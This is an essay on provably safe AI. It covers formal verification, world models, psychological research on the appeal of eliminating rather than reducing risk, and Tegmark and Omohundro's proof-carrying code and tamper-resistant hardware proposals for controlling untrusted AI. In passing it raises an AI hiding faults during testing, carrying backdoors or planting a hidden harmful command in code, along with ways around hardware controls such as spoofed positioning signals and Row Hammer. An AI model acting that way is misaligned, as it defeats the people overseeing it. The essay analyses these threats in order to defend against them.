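# The appeal and the feasibility of provably safe AI

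## What a proof of safety says

Several research programmes on provably safe AI aim to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause certain kinds of harm, or that the probability of such harm is below a stated bound. Developers currently rely mostly on tests in which they and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the developers then fix the problems found. Advocates of proof think testing can never justify enough confidence in a system able to do great damage. Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt how much a proof establishes about the real world, which depends on the proof's assumptions.

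### Proving and testing

Formal verification means proving that a mathematically described system has a stated property, with a machine checking each step of the proof. The system may be a program, a chip design or a vehicle's controller. The property has to be a precise statement, such as "nobody can log in without a valid password".

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the computer scientist Hoare examined a small program that divides a whole number x by another, y, by repeatedly subtracting y until the remainder is smaller than y. He proved that whenever the program finishes, the quotient q and the remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. Hoare wrote that programmers of his day usually ran a program on a fair variety of cases and, if the answers were right, concluded that it always worked. Testing all of the roughly 18 billion billion pairs of 32-bit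 numbers would take more than 580 years at a billion tests a second, while Hoare's twelve-line proof covers every pair.

According to *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020), an advantage of formal verification is that nobody has to try inputs one at a time, which is impossible to finish when there are infinitely many. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra went further and exaggerated, claiming that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* reports that the essay in which he made this claim also allows an exception: if a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them does prove it correct. This exception is little help with a system that takes in photographs or conversations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which testers examined in detail for months.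 Users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Hoare's theorem applies only "whenever the program finishes". If a user asks the program to divide by zero, it subtracts zero forever. The theorem is still true because that run never ends, and Hoare acknowledged that the property he had proved was necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A user who heard only that somebody had "proved the division program correct" might not expect this.

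### Hard to find, easy to check

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding one is a search problem. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the allowed length. An alphabet of 50 symbols yields roughly 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and interesting proofs are much longer.

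A proof checker goes through a proof line by line, confirming that each line follows from the rule and earlier lines cited for it. The effort grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in fully formal notation. A Metamath verifier can be written in 300 lines of Python, and it can check any proof from the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all of mainstream mathematics.

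In a 1949 talk, whose text Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?*, Alan Turing explained how a proof's author can make it easier to check. Suppose you are given five four-digit numbers and their total, 26104. You have to check the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If you are also given the total of each column, you can check the columns separately, in any order, and finish with a small addition. Turing wanted programmers to help whoever checked their programs in the same way, by writing down what should be true of the machine at chosen points in the program.

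This matters for AI because a checker works equally well when nobody trusts the author of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. People could therefore let an AI they do not understand write both a program and its proof, and rely only on the few hundred lines of the checker. This proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software comes with a proof that running it will satisfy given requirements. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls the AI version "vericoding", in which a person writes the formal requirement and the AI produces the code and the proof.

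A person still has to read the theorem and judge whether it is the one they need. A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as stated, and it does this equally reliably whether or not the theorem is useful.

### World model, specification, verifier

Hoare's theorem is about numbers inside a computer, but safety is mostly about what happens in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues combine three components to address this.

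A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can cover the system's outputs but not their consequences. The model need not cover everything. For a self-driving car, it might include roads, weather, other vehicles and pedestrians, in as much detail as the property being proved requires.

A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Some specifications are fairly easy to write, such as one requiring that a DNA synthesiser never produce certain pathogens. "Never take an action that harms a human" is harder to specify because it requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing proposals for both, but grant that neither is easy to formalise in general.

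The verifier is the procedure that shows the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the chance that it does not. The simplest kind searches for a proof and then checks it mechanically.

Wing writes the result as

E, M ⊨ P

where M is the system, E its environment, P the property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". In words: if the model of the world is right, the system meets the specification. She adds that whoever does the verifying has to assume that E and P are themselves correct. Hoare attached a similar proviso to his own proofs. They hold provided that the machine and the programming language obey the axioms, and even a user with proofs about the program, the compiler and the hardware has a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

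Test results also depend on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a car that has driven a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Any safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be false. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

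### A robot and a line

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a painted line, behind which people work. It moves in steps.

- **World model:** in one step the robot moves at most 1 metre.
- **Controller:** before each step the robot measures its distance from the line. If the distance is less than 2 metres, it stops and stays where it is.
- **Specification:** the robot never comes closer to the line than 1 metre.

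Let dₙ be the distance in metres after n steps, and suppose the robot starts at least 1 metre away, so d₀ ≥ 1. We prove by induction that dₙ ≥ 1 for every n, by showing that if dₙ ≥ 1, then dₙ₊₁ ≥ 1. Assume dₙ ≥ 1. There are two cases.

- If dₙ < 2, the robot stays put, and dₙ₊₁ = dₙ ≥ 1.
- If dₙ ≥ 2, the robot moves at most 1 metre, and dₙ₊₁ ≥ dₙ − 1 ≥ 1.

The claim is an invariant, meaning a property that every step preserves. Since it holds at the start, it holds after any number of steps, on every one of the infinitely many paths the robot could follow. Meyer (2013) teaches this method to students at MIT as Floyd's invariant principle, and Hoare's rule for program loops rests on the same reasoning.

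Now suppose somebody mops the floor. The controller permits a step when the robot is exactly 2 metres from the line. The robot slides on a wet patch, so the step carries it 1.5 metres and it stops half a metre from the line. The proof is still valid, but its premise that a step covers at most 1 metre, which came from the world model, is false on this floor.

An engineer who had thought of wet floors could have allowed for them. If a step covers at most s metres and the robot stops at any distance below t metres, the same induction shows that a robot starting at least t − s metres away never comes closer than that. With s = 1.5, the controller needs t = 2.5 to keep the robot at least a metre away. But this repair needs a reliable limit on how far the robot can slide, and a limit that holds on wet floors may not hold if someone spills oil.

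Another option is to estimate how often the model fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each step, then a system proved safe over n steps should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the robot hits a wet patch on one step in a thousand. Over 1,000 steps, the formula guarantees a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The true probability would be much higher, since most slides happen far from the line and do no harm. But the guarantee still depends on ε, which has to be estimated by observing real floors and can't be derived by logic.

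Now suppose the floor is dry. The robot behaves exactly as the model describes and stops 1 metre from the line. A worker drops a tool and leans 80 centimetres over the line to pick it up, which puts her head 20 centimetres from the machine. If she had leaned more than a metre over the line while the robot was still approaching, it could have hit her. This time the theorem is true of the actual robot, and making ε smaller would not help her. The specification failed because it concerned the distance to the line, which was only a stand-in for the people behind it.

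A better specification would require the robot to keep 1 metre from every person. The world model would then have to include where people are, how fast they can lean, and whether the sensors register an arm. A specification closer to what people care about tends to require the model to cover more, so the two kinds of failure are less separate in practice than they seem.

### From program proofs to AI

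The history of such proofs begins with a talk Turing gave in 1949. His example was a routine that computes n factorial (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using only addition. He showed how to check that its answer is right. He also showed how to check that it eventually stops, by naming a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine halts. The method is still used, and Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* restates the routine and its invariants for Why3, a modern verification tool. Such proofs also still depend on conditions. Turing remarked that the answer must be less than 2⁴⁰, which the factorial of 15 already exceeds, and that he had ignored this condition.

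In 1967 Robert Floyd attached logical assertions to the arrows of a program's flowchart, and two years later Hoare gave rules for reasoning directly about program text. He wrote "P{Q}R" to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes, so the notation itself expressed a conditional claim. Industry later adopted descendants of these methods, mainly for chips and then for critical software. Wing lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the users.

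In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what it would take to formally verify systems that learn. Verification requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove, and they found problems with all three. A learning system changes as it meets new data. It may be impossible even to list the variables that a model of rush-hour traffic should contain. And nobody knows how to define formally what counts as recognising a pedestrian. For this last problem, they proposed leaving the recogniser unspecified and stating a property of the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. That property is easy to write, but the street is still difficult to model.

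Wing raised a related worry in 2020. A machine-learned system has to work on data nobody has seen yet, so a proof about it needs assumptions about those data. She asked how anyone could trust those assumptions.

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 were more ambitious. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to use proof to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every area, with hardware that runs only programs with a proof of compliance. A year later they were among seventeen authors, including Dalrymple, Seshia and Wing, who named the wider family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI" and argued that AI posing serious risks should carry a quantitative guarantee relative to a stated world model.

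Over those 75 years, the property to prove grew from "returns n factorial" to "does not harm people", and the environment grew from a few lines of computer memory to cities and everyone in them. The "if" in the proof, meaning the assumptions it depends on, grew too, and a summary can easily leave them out. Dalrymple and colleagues keep them in their definition. Tegmark and Omohundro, in their abstract, call their path the only one that "guarantees safe controlled AGI". The technology news site The Decoder described their plan as forcing AI systems to perform only actions that are provably safe and beneficial to humans. Someone who read only that description would think the woman leaning over the line was safe.

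## Why removing a risk appeals more than reducing it

Calling a system "provably safe" suggests that a danger has been eliminated, whereas tests and repairs only reduce it. People tend to value eliminating a risk more than reducing another risk by the same amount. Psychologists and economists have observed this tendency since the 1970s in choices about gambles, insurance, vaccines, household poisons and toxic waste. If it extends to AI, a proof will attract more support than other methods that reduce risk equally, and people will be inclined to forget the proof's assumptions. But people also have good reasons to want certainty, and some apply strongly to AI.

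### The certainty effect

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, then about a month's income for a family, and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80% took the certain 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the larger prize.

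These two majorities conflict with expected utility theory, economists' standard account of rational choice. In this theory, people multiply the value they place on each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let u(x) be the value of winning x, with u(0) = 0. Anyone who takes the certain 3,000 must have u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so the same person should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky explained the reversal by the certainty effect, the tendency to favor certain outcomes over nearly certain ones by more than the difference in probability justifies.

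People like certainty when the outcome is good, as in "nothing bad will happen", but not when it is bad. When Kahneman and Tversky turned the prizes into losses, 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to losing 3,000 for certain.

Kahneman and Tversky also asked 95 Stanford students to imagine an insurance policy against fire or theft, at a premium that left them undecided about whether to buy it. The students then heard about probabilistic insurance, for which the customer pays half the premium. If there is damage, there is a 50% chance that the customer pays the other half and the insurer covers the whole loss. Otherwise the insurer returns the payment and the customer bears the loss. A policy that covered accidents only on odd dates would work roughly like this. Eighty percent of the students said they would not buy probabilistic insurance.

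Kahneman and Tversky proved that, under expected utility theory, anyone who is undecided about the full policy and values each extra pound a little less than the one before must prefer the half-price, probabilistic version, yet people turned it down. They also pointed out that people buy probabilistic insurance whenever they fit a burglar alarm or replace old tyres, since both make a loss less likely without ruling it out. Testing an AI system and fixing the faults found gives the same kind of protection.

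### The weight of the last few percentage points

Tversky and Kahneman later put numbers on this. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they fitted a formula to the choices that 25 graduate students made among gambles for money. It converts the probability p of a loss into a weight w(p), which describes how heavily the loss counts in the decision:

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

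Under expected utility theory, w(p) would equal p. For a 5% chance of a loss, 0.05^0.69 is about 0.1266 and 0.95^0.69 is about 0.9652, so the sum in the brackets is 1.0918. Raising this to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.1357, and 0.1266 / 1.1357 is about 0.111. A 5% risk therefore counts as if it were about 11%. The same steps give a weight of 0.170 for a 10% risk, and a risk of zero has a weight of zero. The value of a cut in risk is the weight before the cut minus the weight after it.

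| Cut in risk | Fall in weight |
|---|---|
| 5% to 0 | 0.111 |
| 10% to 5% | 0.059 |
| 50% to 45% | 0.031 |
| 100% to 95% | 0.150 |

Each row shows a reduction of five percentage points. Going from 5% to zero counts for nearly twice as much as going from 10% to 5%, and more than three times as much as going from 50% to 45%. A measure would have to cut a 10% risk to about 1.8% to count for as much as eliminating a 5% risk. The bottom row shows that the formula also gives extra weight to the first reduction from certain disaster, which may matter to anyone who thinks that disaster is otherwise assured.

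I would not read the decimals too literally, because they come from the median choices of a few students with modest sums at stake. Kahneman and Tversky themselves warned in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them, and the formula cannot represent people ignoring them.

### Paying for the last few injuries

*An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987) describes interviews with more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, who used either insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner. Each shopper examined an invented product with a professionally printed label. The interviewer said that the current product caused two types of injury, with 15 injuries of each type for every 10,000 bottles, and asked how much more the shopper would pay for safer versions.

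Insecticide users without young children would pay an average of $1.04 on top of a $10 price to cut both injuries from 15 to 10, $1.37 to cut them to 5, and $3.78 to cut them to zero. The middle step, from 10 to 5, was therefore worth about $0.34, and the last step, from 5 to zero, was worth $2.41, roughly seven times as much for the same reduction. Households with young children valued the last step at $5.71 and the middle one at $0.54. The pattern was weaker for toilet bowl cleaner. The last step was still worth about four times the middle one, but households with young children valued the last step no more than the first.

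Viscusi and colleagues considered three explanations for this premium. People may overestimate small risks, so that removing one seems a bigger change than it is. They may give small probabilities too much weight even when they know them, as prospect theory implies. Or they may be paying to stop worrying, which would be rational. To test the last explanation, Viscusi and colleagues compared what people would pay to remove each risk separately with what they would pay to remove both. Insecticide users without young children would pay $2.05 to eliminate one type of poisoning, $1.85 to eliminate the other, and $3.78 to eliminate both, slightly less than the sum. If they were mainly paying for peace of mind, they should have been willing to pay more than the sum for a bottle with neither risk. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that worry was not driving the premium.

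Prospect theory does not explain everything here either. By its formula, the step from 15 to 10 should matter least, but shoppers said they would pay about three times as much for it as for the step from 10 to 5. Many of them may have ignored the number of injuries and had one price in mind for "safer" and a much higher one for "safe". The shoppers were also not spending real money, and Viscusi and colleagues did not design the study to estimate what the wider population would pay.

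### Two landfills

The studies described so far measure how much people like reducing a risk to zero. Zero-risk bias is the stronger claim that people will eliminate one risk entirely even when another option would reduce total risk more. *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, 1993) tested this claim with a postal questionnaire sent to legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and experts on waste policy.

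One question described two cities with leaking landfills. The larger city, with two million people, would have 8 cases of cancer a year, and the smaller, with one million, would have 4. Respondents ranked three clean-up plans, each of which would prevent 6 cases. One would partially clean both sites, leaving 4 cases in the larger city and 2 in the smaller. Another would concentrate on the larger city, leaving 3 cases in each. The third would clean the smaller city's site completely, leaving no cases there and 6 in the larger city. For half the respondents, Baron and colleagues made the complete clean-up worse, so that it left 7 cases in the larger city and prevented only 5 in total.

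When the totals were equal, 18% ranked the complete clean-up first. When it prevented one case fewer, 42% did not rank it last, and 11% still ranked it first. Baron and colleagues concluded that people show a zero-risk bias, and suggested it might help explain why American law required complete clean-ups that critics thought wasteful. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most, while economists and waste experts showed it least.

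These figures give only limited support to the idea that people prefer removing a risk to reducing it. Someone who ranked three equally good plans at random would put the complete clean-up first a third of the time. Only 18% of respondents put it first, which suggests that most people found something else more attractive, possibly fairness. Both cities start with 4 cases per million people, and only the partial clean-up of both leaves them equal, at 2 per million each. The better evidence is the 11% who put the complete clean-up first although it prevented fewer cancers, but they were a small minority. Response rates ranged from 9% of legislators to 45% of judges, and Baron and colleagues called their conclusions about bias tentative because a postal survey cannot establish why people answered as they did.

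Schneider and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Zero-Risk Bias*, tested whether the bias was an artefact of the methods used to measure it. Across four studies, they compared questionnaires with behavioural tasks, and forced choices with tasks in which people divided resources freely. The bias persisted across methods, but it depended heavily on the situation. People showed it more in abstract tasks than in concrete ones. Those who chose zero risk in one task were not especially likely to do so in another, which makes it hard to regard the bias as a fixed trait. People also seemed to find a zero-risk strategy suitable when the task involved lottery urns but not when it involved patients, where fairness affected their choices.

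The certainty effect has stronger evidence behind it. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated the results for 94% of the items, though with somewhat smaller effects. This suggests that people are more likely to overvalue a guarantee of safe AI than to knowingly choose one over a plan that saves more lives. The finding about abstract tasks counts against this, because choosing between strategies for controlling machines that nobody has built is a very abstract task.

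### Certain, if the model is right

In the landfill question, the smaller city's cancers do fall to zero. A proof about an AI system removes the risk only if the proof's world model and specification are right, so the pseudocertainty effect fits this case better than zero-risk bias does.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, described a two-stage game to 85 people. The game had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would receive whichever option they had picked in advance, either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. Of these people, 74% picked the $30. It was certain only for players who reached the second stage, so the overall chance of getting it was 25%, and the chance of getting $45 was 25% × 80% = 20%. When Tversky and Kahneman offered another 81 people the same odds in a single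 stage, only 42% chose the $30.

In a further group of 77 people, who faced no first stage, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. The players in the two-stage game chose in much the same way, as if they had already reached the second stage, though they knew they probably never would. The pseudocertainty effect is this habit of treating an outcome as certain when it is certain only if an uncertain condition holds.

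Tversky and Kahneman discussed an example from work by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, in which a vaccine reduces the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. The vaccine can be described as effective in half of all cases, or as giving complete protection against one of two equally common strains with identical symptoms and none against the other. The chance of falling ill is the same in both descriptions, but people found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully stopping one strain.

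The formula from 1992 suggests how large the difference might be. Cutting a 20% risk to 10% lowers its weight from about 0.257 to 0.170, a fall of 0.087. For someone who thinks only about the strain that the vaccine stops, a 10% risk falls to zero and the weight falls by 0.170, so the same vaccine seems almost twice as valuable.

A proof of safety has the same structure as the two-stage game. The first stage determines whether the world behaves as the model describes, and the second determines what the system does if so. The warehouse robot's proof left no doubt about the second stage, but the first depended on a step never carrying the robot more than a metre, which was false on the mopped floor. A manager who heard that the robot "never comes within a metre of the line" would be thinking only about the second stage.

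The certainty effect adds to the appeal of a conditional proof only when people forget the condition. Someone who kept the condition in mind would see a reduced risk and would not give it the extra value people place on eliminating a risk.

The comparison is imperfect because Tversky and Kahneman told their players the odds of getting through the first stage, while nobody can state with much confidence the odds that a model of a city or an economy is right. Not knowing the odds might make people warier than the players were. It might also make the condition easier to forget, because no number reminds people of it.

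### How people talk about guarantees

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said in the episode *Guaranteed Safe AI* that he is always looking for solutions that could make AI "safe enough that we no longer really need to worry about AI safety". His guests were Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who both contributed to the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Labenz understandably wants what the shoppers in Greensboro paid extra for, which was to have one less danger to worry about.

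Labenz told listeners that even the best attempt to apply the framework today could not ensure that nothing major would go wrong. He later described his talk of solutions that "really work" as somewhat tongue in cheek, and said he liked the framework because it replaces the question of whether safety is "solved" with something closer to an engineering tolerance.

His guests spoke the same way. Ammann said that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now say that a particular bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in the next ten years, provided nobody overloads it. Goldhaber hoped for similar figures for AI that helps to run a power grid. Both see guarantees as one part of a wider set of protections, and neither promised zero risk.

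The names and titles make stronger claims than the explanations in the papers. "Guaranteed safe" and "provably safe" sound as if the risk has been eliminated, and Tegmark and Omohundro's title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". Many people will hear only the names, and the studies of pseudocertainty suggest that even those who read the papers' qualifications may give them too little weight.

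A low enough risk brings people the same relief as no risk, as long as they have good reason to believe it is that low. Hardly anyone thinks about collapse while driving over a bridge, for example, even though the risk isn't exactly zero.

### Reasons for wanting certainty that involve no bias

When a loss would be permanent, removing the last part of a recurring risk can be worth more than removing the earlier parts. Suppose a civilisation faces a 1% chance of destruction every year. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Halving the yearly risk to 0.5% raises that to about 61%, a gain of 24 percentage points. Removing the other half raises it to 100%, a gain of 39 points. Over a thousand years, halving the risk still leaves less than a 1% chance of survival, so almost all of the benefit comes from removing the rest.

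This argument holds only if the danger recurs. If the danger arises only once, cutting the probability of disaster from 10% to 5% saves the same number of lives on average as cutting it from 5% to 0, even if the disaster is permanent. The risk must also actually fall to zero, or at least keep falling from year to year. If a proof's assumptions fail disastrously in one year out of 200, the yearly risk is still 0.5%.

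Another reason to prefer removing a risk is that an adversary may search for whatever risk remains. Suppose a building has 100 unlocked doors. If a stranger tries one door at random, each added lock lowers his chance of getting in by one percentage point. But a burglar with all night will try every door, so the first 99 locks only delay him, and the hundredth keeps him out. Against the burglar, it is correct to strongly prefer locking all 100 doors to locking 99.

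People try to defeat AI safety measures, as users did when they got around ChatGPT's precautions, and the AI itself might too. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann argued that testing alone can't be enough, partly because a system might actively hide its faults during testing or contain backdoors that testers would struggle to find. If so, testing would systematically miss some failures, and a low failure rate in tests would be weak evidence of safety after release. A proof that covers every input would include the inputs that trigger these hidden failures. But it rules out only the routes to failure included in the model it relies on, and a capable adversary has every reason to look for others.

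Distrust between rivals also makes proof appealing. Suppose two competing companies or governments would each accept limits on their most powerful systems if they could be sure that the other side's systems were safe. If one side reports that its testers reduced the risk by 90%, the other has no reason to believe them, but it could check a formal proof with a proof checker that it wrote itself. This is a reason to want evidence that anybody can check, which is not quite the same as wanting certainty. A checkable proof that the risk is below one in a million would do nearly as well as a proof that it is zero. The rivals would still have to agree on the specification and the world model, and a suspicious government could find plenty to dispute in both.

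Finally, somebody has to watch a risk that remains. Viscusi and colleagues listed the effort of thinking about an uncertain danger as one rational reason to pay extra to eliminate it, though they doubted that it explained what their shoppers would pay. Insecticide takes only a moment's care. Watching a powerful AI system might take teams of people working indefinitely, and an owner who could safely dismiss them would save a lot of money. A conditional proof would save less, because somebody would have to keep checking that the condition still holds.

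The participants in these experiments chose between gambles, insurance policies, vaccines, bottles and landfills. It is reasonable to infer that the same habits draw people towards provably safe AI, but none of the experiments tested choices between strategies for AI safety. Even if the inference is correct, it does not show that the proposals are wrong, because people can overvalue something worth having.

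It would not be hard to test directly whether pseudocertainty affects how people judge AI safety plans. Researchers could tell one group that a plan halves the risk of a disaster, and tell another that the same plan completely prevents the disaster whenever a certain model of the world is right, and that the model covers half of the risk. If the second group liked the plan better, that would be pseudocertainty. The researchers could then lower the share of the risk that the model is said to cover. People who want a guarantee because of permanent losses, adversaries or distrust should lose interest quickly as the share falls, because those reasons all depend on the model's assumptions being true. People who have stopped noticing the assumptions would hardly change their answers.

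## The view that only provable systems can be controlled

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who heads the organisation Beneficial AI Research, think that proof is probably the only way to keep control of AI more intelligent than people. They assume that such an AI may be hostile, or may work for somebody who is. A clever enough opponent might defeat guards, passwords and persuasion, but even a superintelligence can't find two even numbers with an odd sum. Tegmark and Omohundro want the barriers around AI to be equally firm. In a December 2023 talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he meant "provable" in the sense that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible, not in the weaker sense of persuading a judge.

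### Why goodwill is not enough

AI companies try to make their models behave well, partly by training them on people's preferences between answers. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate against an adversary. They cite a result by Wolf and colleagues that if training makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it, hostile prompts can still bring it out. One company's careful training also does not restrain anyone else. When Meta gave academics access to a powerful language model, its weights (the numbers that define it) leaked within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity.

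Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that only provable systems can be controlled starts from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way.

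For a small machine, this is easy to see without Gödel. Suppose an electronic door lock has 10,000 states. If no sequence of inputs opens the door without a valid code, a list of every state the lock can reach is a proof of that. But a device with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A safe system may therefore have a proof that nobody ever finds, so a failed search for a proof does not show that there is a flaw. The argument also needs axioms that describe the whole system, and even a complete description of the lock's electronics does not cover someone forcing the door with a crowbar.

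Tegmark and Omohundro also consider a world whose infrastructure is safe but where nobody has written out the proofs. People there would have to rely on evidence of safety, which a capable adversary could fabricate. They therefore want explicit proofs that anyone can check.

### Proof-carrying code, step by step

Proof-carrying code is how they would get useful work out of an AI that nobody trusts.

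1. People write the specification, with AI helping them to notice what they have left out.
2. The untrusted AI works out how to do the task by any means it likes, including training a neural network.
3. The AI writes a program that does the task and a formal proof that the program meets the specification.
4. The computer that will run the program first checks the proof, using a checker that people wrote, and refuses to run the program if the check fails.

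Suppose an AI writes a new controller for the warehouse robot and hides a command in it to drive over the line at full speed on 1 January. No valid proof exists for this controller, because a proof has to cover every step the controller can take, and this one brings the robot closer than a metre. The checker will therefore reject the program. It will also reject a harmless controller if the AI fails to find a proof for it. An AI that is bad at proving things therefore leaves people without some useful programs, but it does not make them less safe.

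Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the programs people finally run would mostly not be neural networks, which they expect to be controversial. They think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. In their view, networks excel at learning, but once a network has found a good method, ordinary software can carry it out just as efficiently. The AI might write the method down itself, as physicists write equations for falling objects. Or other AI tools might extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. They concede that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can write down its own methods, and that some researchers think this would be too late.

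In his November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be written as code grows with its intelligence. Cats can't code, he said, while people can express a modest fraction of what they know in Python. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and would then verify it, rather than put him at the controls.

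Much depends on this conjecture. People recognise faces easily but can't write down how they do it. If much of an AI's skill is like that, the verified program will perform worse than the network it came from, and somebody will be tempted to run the network instead. A commenter on the 2024 post by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, thought that demanding proofs for every dangerous use of AI was almost certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Omohundro holds that an AI that can't supply a proof should not act in a dangerous setting.

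### Hardware that enforces the proofs

A proof checker is no help if an AI can use a computer that doesn't have one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore extend the idea to hardware. They propose provable contracts, which are formal rules that secure hardware checks before it allows an action. They call hardware that operates under such a contract provably compliant. A graphics chip of this kind would run only proof-carrying code, and no program could get round the restriction. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

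They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. The chips would not run an uncertified design program, the DNA synthesiser would not make the sequence, and the drones would not fly. To carry out the attack, the group would have to get past every one of these barriers.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software would produce only designs "provably safe for humans", which seems to require proving theorems about human biology. Omohundro has since described a simpler scheme, in which a biosafety board would approve certain sequences and digitally sign each one, and the synthesiser would make only signed sequences. The theorem would then be about the machine's controls, and the board would still make the biological judgement.

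The owner of a synthesiser might open it up and disconnect the controls. Tegmark and Omohundro would fit such devices with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields. When the sensors detect tampering, the hardware erases its cryptographic keys, so the intruder can't extract them or use them to impersonate the device. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. But they point out that an attacker who can't take over a machine can still disable it by setting off its sensors.

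An AI chip might have an expiry date, or need a steady supply of digital tokens that a regulator could cut off. A "geofenced" chip would contain a satellite-positioning receiver and a rule about where it may operate. The geofence works only if the receiver reports its true position, and attackers can fake positioning signals. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems, and suggest using several sensors and comparing their readings.

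Each layer's proof relies on the layer below. Hoare's proofs depended on reliable electronics, and a proof about a chip depends on nobody having altered the chip. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI* (2025), discusses an attack called Row Hammer that exploits this dependence. In many memory chips, repeatedly reading certain cells flips bits in neighbouring cells. A program can thus change data it has no permission to touch, using only permitted operations. Omohundro proposes having AI write programs with a proof that they never use the dangerous access patterns. That could work for Row Hammer, because engineers know about it, but they can't write a rule against a similar effect that nobody has discovered.

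The digital signatures raise a different difficulty, because their security rests on an unproven assumption. Cryptographers believe that forging one would take far too long, but nobody has proved this, and Omohundro acknowledges that they add such beliefs to their axioms. A superintelligence couldn't find two even numbers with an odd sum, since that is provably impossible, but it might find a fast way to forge a signature. He notes that some cryptography avoids unproven assumptions of this kind, though it is less convenient to use.

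### Known physics and usable models

Since 2024 Omohundro has answered many critics in online discussions, some of whom raised the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Omohundro replied that engineers only need to verify the programs they use, and can design those so that verification is feasible. For example, if nobody can predict how long a program's search for a solution will take, the designer can add a timer that ends the search after a minute and switches to a safe fallback. It is then easy to prove that the search won't run for longer than a minute. This answers the objection, but it means people have to give up any design they can't verify.

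Critics also objected that physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of rules from which to prove anything. Omohundro replied that the fundamental rules for everyday life are already known. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The claim applies to energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle and excludes places such as black holes. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, so an attacker would need at least ten billion times that energy to leave the theory's range.

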